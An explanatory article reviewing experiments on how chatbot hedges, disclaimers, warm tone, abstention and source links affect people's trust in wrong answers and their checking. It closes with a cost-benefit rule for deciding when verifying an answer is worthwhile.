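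The two scorers agreed only moderately at first on which answers contained a hedge, so they reread their definitions and scored the answers again. They did not count weaker qualifiers such as "likely" as hedges. They also relabeled 247 replies that asked for clarification, most of which they had marked as wrong answers. That correction was sensible, but they made it after seeing the replies. The share of wrong answers without a hedge varied by model, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

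### What wording does to trust

People respond to hedges. In experiments described by UC Irvine (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people sets of 40 questions, from high-school to professional level, along with a language model's answers. The participants judged how likely each answer was to be correct. When they saw the model's usual explanations, they consistently overestimated its accuracy.

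The researchers then changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, so that an answer might begin "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also more confident in longer explanations, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

Together, the two studies suggest that hedges could be a good warning but often aren't. Steyvers and colleagues tied each hedge to the model's internal confidence, but in the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, hedges were a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

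Explanations can also mislead people, since they may just make an answer feel complete. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources, which make answers easier to check, reduced reliance on the incorrect ones, as did contradictions that people could see in the explanation.

A friendly tone can also make people more likely to accept an error. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often, but they did not score significantly lower on those questions, perhaps because many who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer chose a different wrong one.

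### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A chatbot can also affect whether people answer a question at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

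The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the rows with money at stake, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| Participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
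| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| No confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| The same, with money at stake and reminders | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| The same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the experiment that measured confidence, with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Putting money at stake helped a little. People asked for the AI's advice on 4.93 of the six questions on average, instead of 5.44, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%.

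When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% sure. Participants who had access to AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that figure is a percentage, answering was a sensible bet by their own estimate. They mostly lost because the AI had made them far too confident.

These experiments show what people do when a chatbot fails, but not how often chatbots fail. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were frequently right on most of the questions, although all three failed the hardest one. Following a chatbot's advice is reasonable when it is usually right, and participants had no indication in the experiments that this one was usually wrong.

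### Experiments on disclaimers

A disclaimer is supposed to correct that kind of overconfidence. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested one on 508 people in Germany in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation on the subject with a chatbot called ChatAI. Half first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might have quality problems.

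The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. The estimated differences were only about an eighth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person. People who had read the disclaimer rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but this effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's ratings were far more strongly related to their existing attitudes to chatbots.

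The disclaimer may have had no significant effect because participants did not take it in. Fifty-five percent failed a check on what they had read about the chatbot's data. But when Greussing and colleagues excluded those participants, the disclaimer still had no significant effect. The researchers also suggest that it was too general.

The chat contained only correct information, so a disclaimer that lowered trust would have made people doubt true statements. The study therefore can't show whether a disclaimer helps people reject false ones.

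*Always Check Important Information!* reports three more experiments with scientific texts written by AI. In all three, the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text. The third also compared a basic disclaimer with none and found no difference. Disclaimers about the AI's strengths raised credibility ratings, but so did disclaimers about its limitations. Admitting a limitation may make a source seem more honest, so a notice that a company hopes will make people more careful could instead make the source more credible to them.

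How credible people rate an answer doesn't necessarily show whether they will act on it. In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Only some saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it did not change how much they followed its advice. In another experiment, researchers discredited AI as a source before people read false information that AI had written. This lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of the false information.

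A third experiment, with 400 people, had more mixed results. Participants worked on logic problems from a law-school entrance test and estimated numbers from pictures, with advice from a language model. The researchers tried adding a permanent disclaimer, highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

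A disclaimer can reduce overreliance without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones, and a study that counts only accepted wrong answers would treat this as a success. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a user accepts them all. If a disclaimer makes the user reject one answer in five at random, the user will accept, on average, 8 wrong answers instead of 10, so overreliance falls by a fifth. But the user will also reject 18 correct answers.

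Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have "the weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures they reviewed. This conclusion is reasonable, but only three of the 18 studies they list tested a general warning or disclaimer. They also found that no study had compared different kinds of content, so nobody knows whether people are more careful with, say, a chatbot's figures than with its descriptions.

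### Warnings about particular weaknesses

More specific warnings look more promising. The same review cites research in which people read a description of where an AI system tended to fail. They became better at spotting errors and deciding when to rely on the system, across three kinds of task. An example of such a warning would be a notice that a chatbot often gets old tax limits wrong.

Abstention also singles out particular answers, but people may react to it in different ways. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make a series of personal-finance decisions. Some had an AI that always gave advice, while others had one that sometimes withheld it and had told them it would. The researchers chose at random when the AI abstained, and all the advice it gave was sound, so any difference in acceptance came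 from the experience of using a selective adviser, not from better advice.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about money accepted more of the selective AI's advice, but those who didn't tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident users tire of weighing the AI's opinion against their own and welcome a break, while less confident users feel they have lost help they needed. Training chatbots to abstain more often may therefore reduce wrong answers but also make some inexperienced users less willing to accept right ones.

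### Intending to check and actually checking

Warnings have a clearer effect on what people say they will do. In a trial published in 2026 as *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues showed 200 people in China aged 60 or over screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and the other about sleep and tiredness. Half of the participants also saw source labels and a short message saying that the answer might be incomplete and recommending that they check authoritative sources.

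This group's intention to check averaged 4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the others. The difference is about half a standard deviation, larger than any effect Greussing and colleagues found for their disclaimer. But a stronger intention to check apparently did not mean less willingness to follow the advice. Average willingness was 4.97 with the added cues and 5.03 without them.

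The trial also included a small test of behavior, in which participants could open a panel of source information after each answer. Of those who had seen the cues, 42% did so at least once, against 27% of the others, but this result was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the groups. Opening a panel is also much easier than comparing an answer with an independent source. Yu and colleagues tested the labels and the message together, so they can't tell which raised people's intentions. The labels had generic names such as "authoritative source A" and did not point to real sources.

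Yazan and colleagues had 199 participants answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which could search the web. The researchers prepared the chatbot's first answer to each question, making three right and three wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

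Eighty-two people checked websites other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and those who generally trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. People checked more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this judgment was a poor guide because it led them to reject the chatbot's answers more often whether those answers were right or wrong.

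Trust therefore helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Participants who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, but knowing more made no clear difference when it was right.

Checking didn't always work either. People who opened more ordinary websites did not get more questions right, although those who consulted more AI sources did. This is probably partly because the researchers chose questions with conflicting or misleading information online. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. Someone could reject that answer without a search by noticing that the question is about one individual animal, not a kind of animal.

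Participants had a search button in front of them and knew that the extension was recording their visits. Both probably encouraged checking, so people outside the study may well check less than the participants did.

Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of overreliance in which researchers planted plausible false statements in a model's replies while 77 people solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip. Those who relied on the model most tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task properly. They also accepted some of the false statements even after hesitating over them.

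Even people with a professional duty to check don't always do it. Courts in several countries have penalized lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented. By May 2026, a public database cited in the same review listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations. This total doesn't measure what proportion of lawyers check their citations, but many of those who didn't check must have heard by then that chatbots invent citations.

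### When checking is worth the trouble

Users can't realistically check everything a chatbot tells them. Yazan and colleagues cite 2025 research finding that about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT at least once a week, and that about one in four of their queries sought information. In another study they cite, 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contained something worth checking. A regular user who checked all of these would save little time by asking a chatbot.

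A simple calculation can help people decide whether to check an answer. If the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost £400, the expected loss is 0.05 × £400 = £20, which is the average loss over many such answers. A check that always finds the error is worth making if it costs less than £20, including the value of the time it takes.

Real checks sometimes miss errors. If *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from a mistake, *d* the chance that a check would find it and *c* the cost of the check, then checking pays when

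*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

The table assumes that a check finds four errors in five (*d* = 0.8).

| Chance of error | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £1 | £0.30 | £0.24 |
| 5% | £400 | £20 | £16 |
| 1% | £400 | £4 | £3.20 |
| 1% | £40,000 | £400 | £320 |

For someone who values their time at £15 an hour, a ten-minute check costs £2.50. It would be worthwhile in every row except the first, where the chatbot is most likely to be wrong but the mistake hardly matters. In the last row, the chance of error is only 1%, but the amount at stake would justify paying a professional for an hour or two.

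The rule treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a small loss that is certain, but someone who could not afford to lose £400 should be willing to spend more than £16 on the check. The chance of error is also hard to estimate, because published rates vary widely with the subject, the model and the way testers grade the answers, but a rough estimate is often enough. In the £40,000 case, a ten-minute check would still be worth doing if the chance of error were only one in 10,000, since it would save £3.20 on average.

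A fixed disclaimer changes none of the four quantities, though it can correct a user who thinks *p* is zero. A link to the relevant page lowers *c*, which may be one reason links reduce overreliance but explanations do not.

A well-placed hedge gives the user a better estimate of *p* for one answer, but it changes the decision whether to check only if it moves the expected saving above or below the cost of checking. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues measured would rarely have changed that decision. With £400 at stake, the error rates they found imply an expected loss of £256 for a hedged answer and £161 for an unhedged one, so a ten-minute check would have been worthwhile for both.

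### Why rarer errors can lead to less checking

As chatbots improve, *p* falls and it makes sense to check less, but people risk stopping too early.

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and a user checks every answer and catches four out of five errors. The user then accepts a wrong answer 1% of the time. A new model lowers the error rate to 2%. The user now accepts a wrong answer 0.4% of the time if they keep checking, but 2% of the time if they stop, which is twice the rate with the worse model. With £400 at stake on each answer, checking would still be worthwhile, because each check would save £6.40 on average and take £2.50 worth of time. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check would save only £1.60, and the user would be right to stop.

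People may stop checking too early because most checks find nothing. If a model gets 5% of answers wrong, a set of 30 answers has about a 79% chance of containing at least one mistake. At an error rate of 2%, the chance is about 45%. More than half of the people who check 30 answers from the more accurate model would therefore find no errors, and they might decide that checking is a waste of time.

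There is little direct evidence that this happens with chatbots. To test it, researchers would have to give some people a chatbot that is often wrong and others one that is rarely wrong, let them discover the mistakes, and record how often they checked the answers. None of the experiments above did this. The advice on the film questions was nearly always wrong, Yazan and colleagues made half of the opening answers wrong, and the financial advice was always sound.

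Some results do fit the idea. In the browser experiment, frequent chatbot users trusted chatbots more, and people who trusted them more checked answers less. Long experience of mostly correct answers could explain this, but people who already trust chatbots may also choose to use them more.

The financial experiment seems to show the opposite. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the AI's advice as the decisions went on, although all of it was sound. The decline was smaller with the AI that sometimes abstained. But Wolczynski and colleagues never told anyone whether the advice had been right, so participants had no way to learn that the AI was reliable. People making real decisions about pensions and investments often lack this feedback too, because a mistake may not show up for years.
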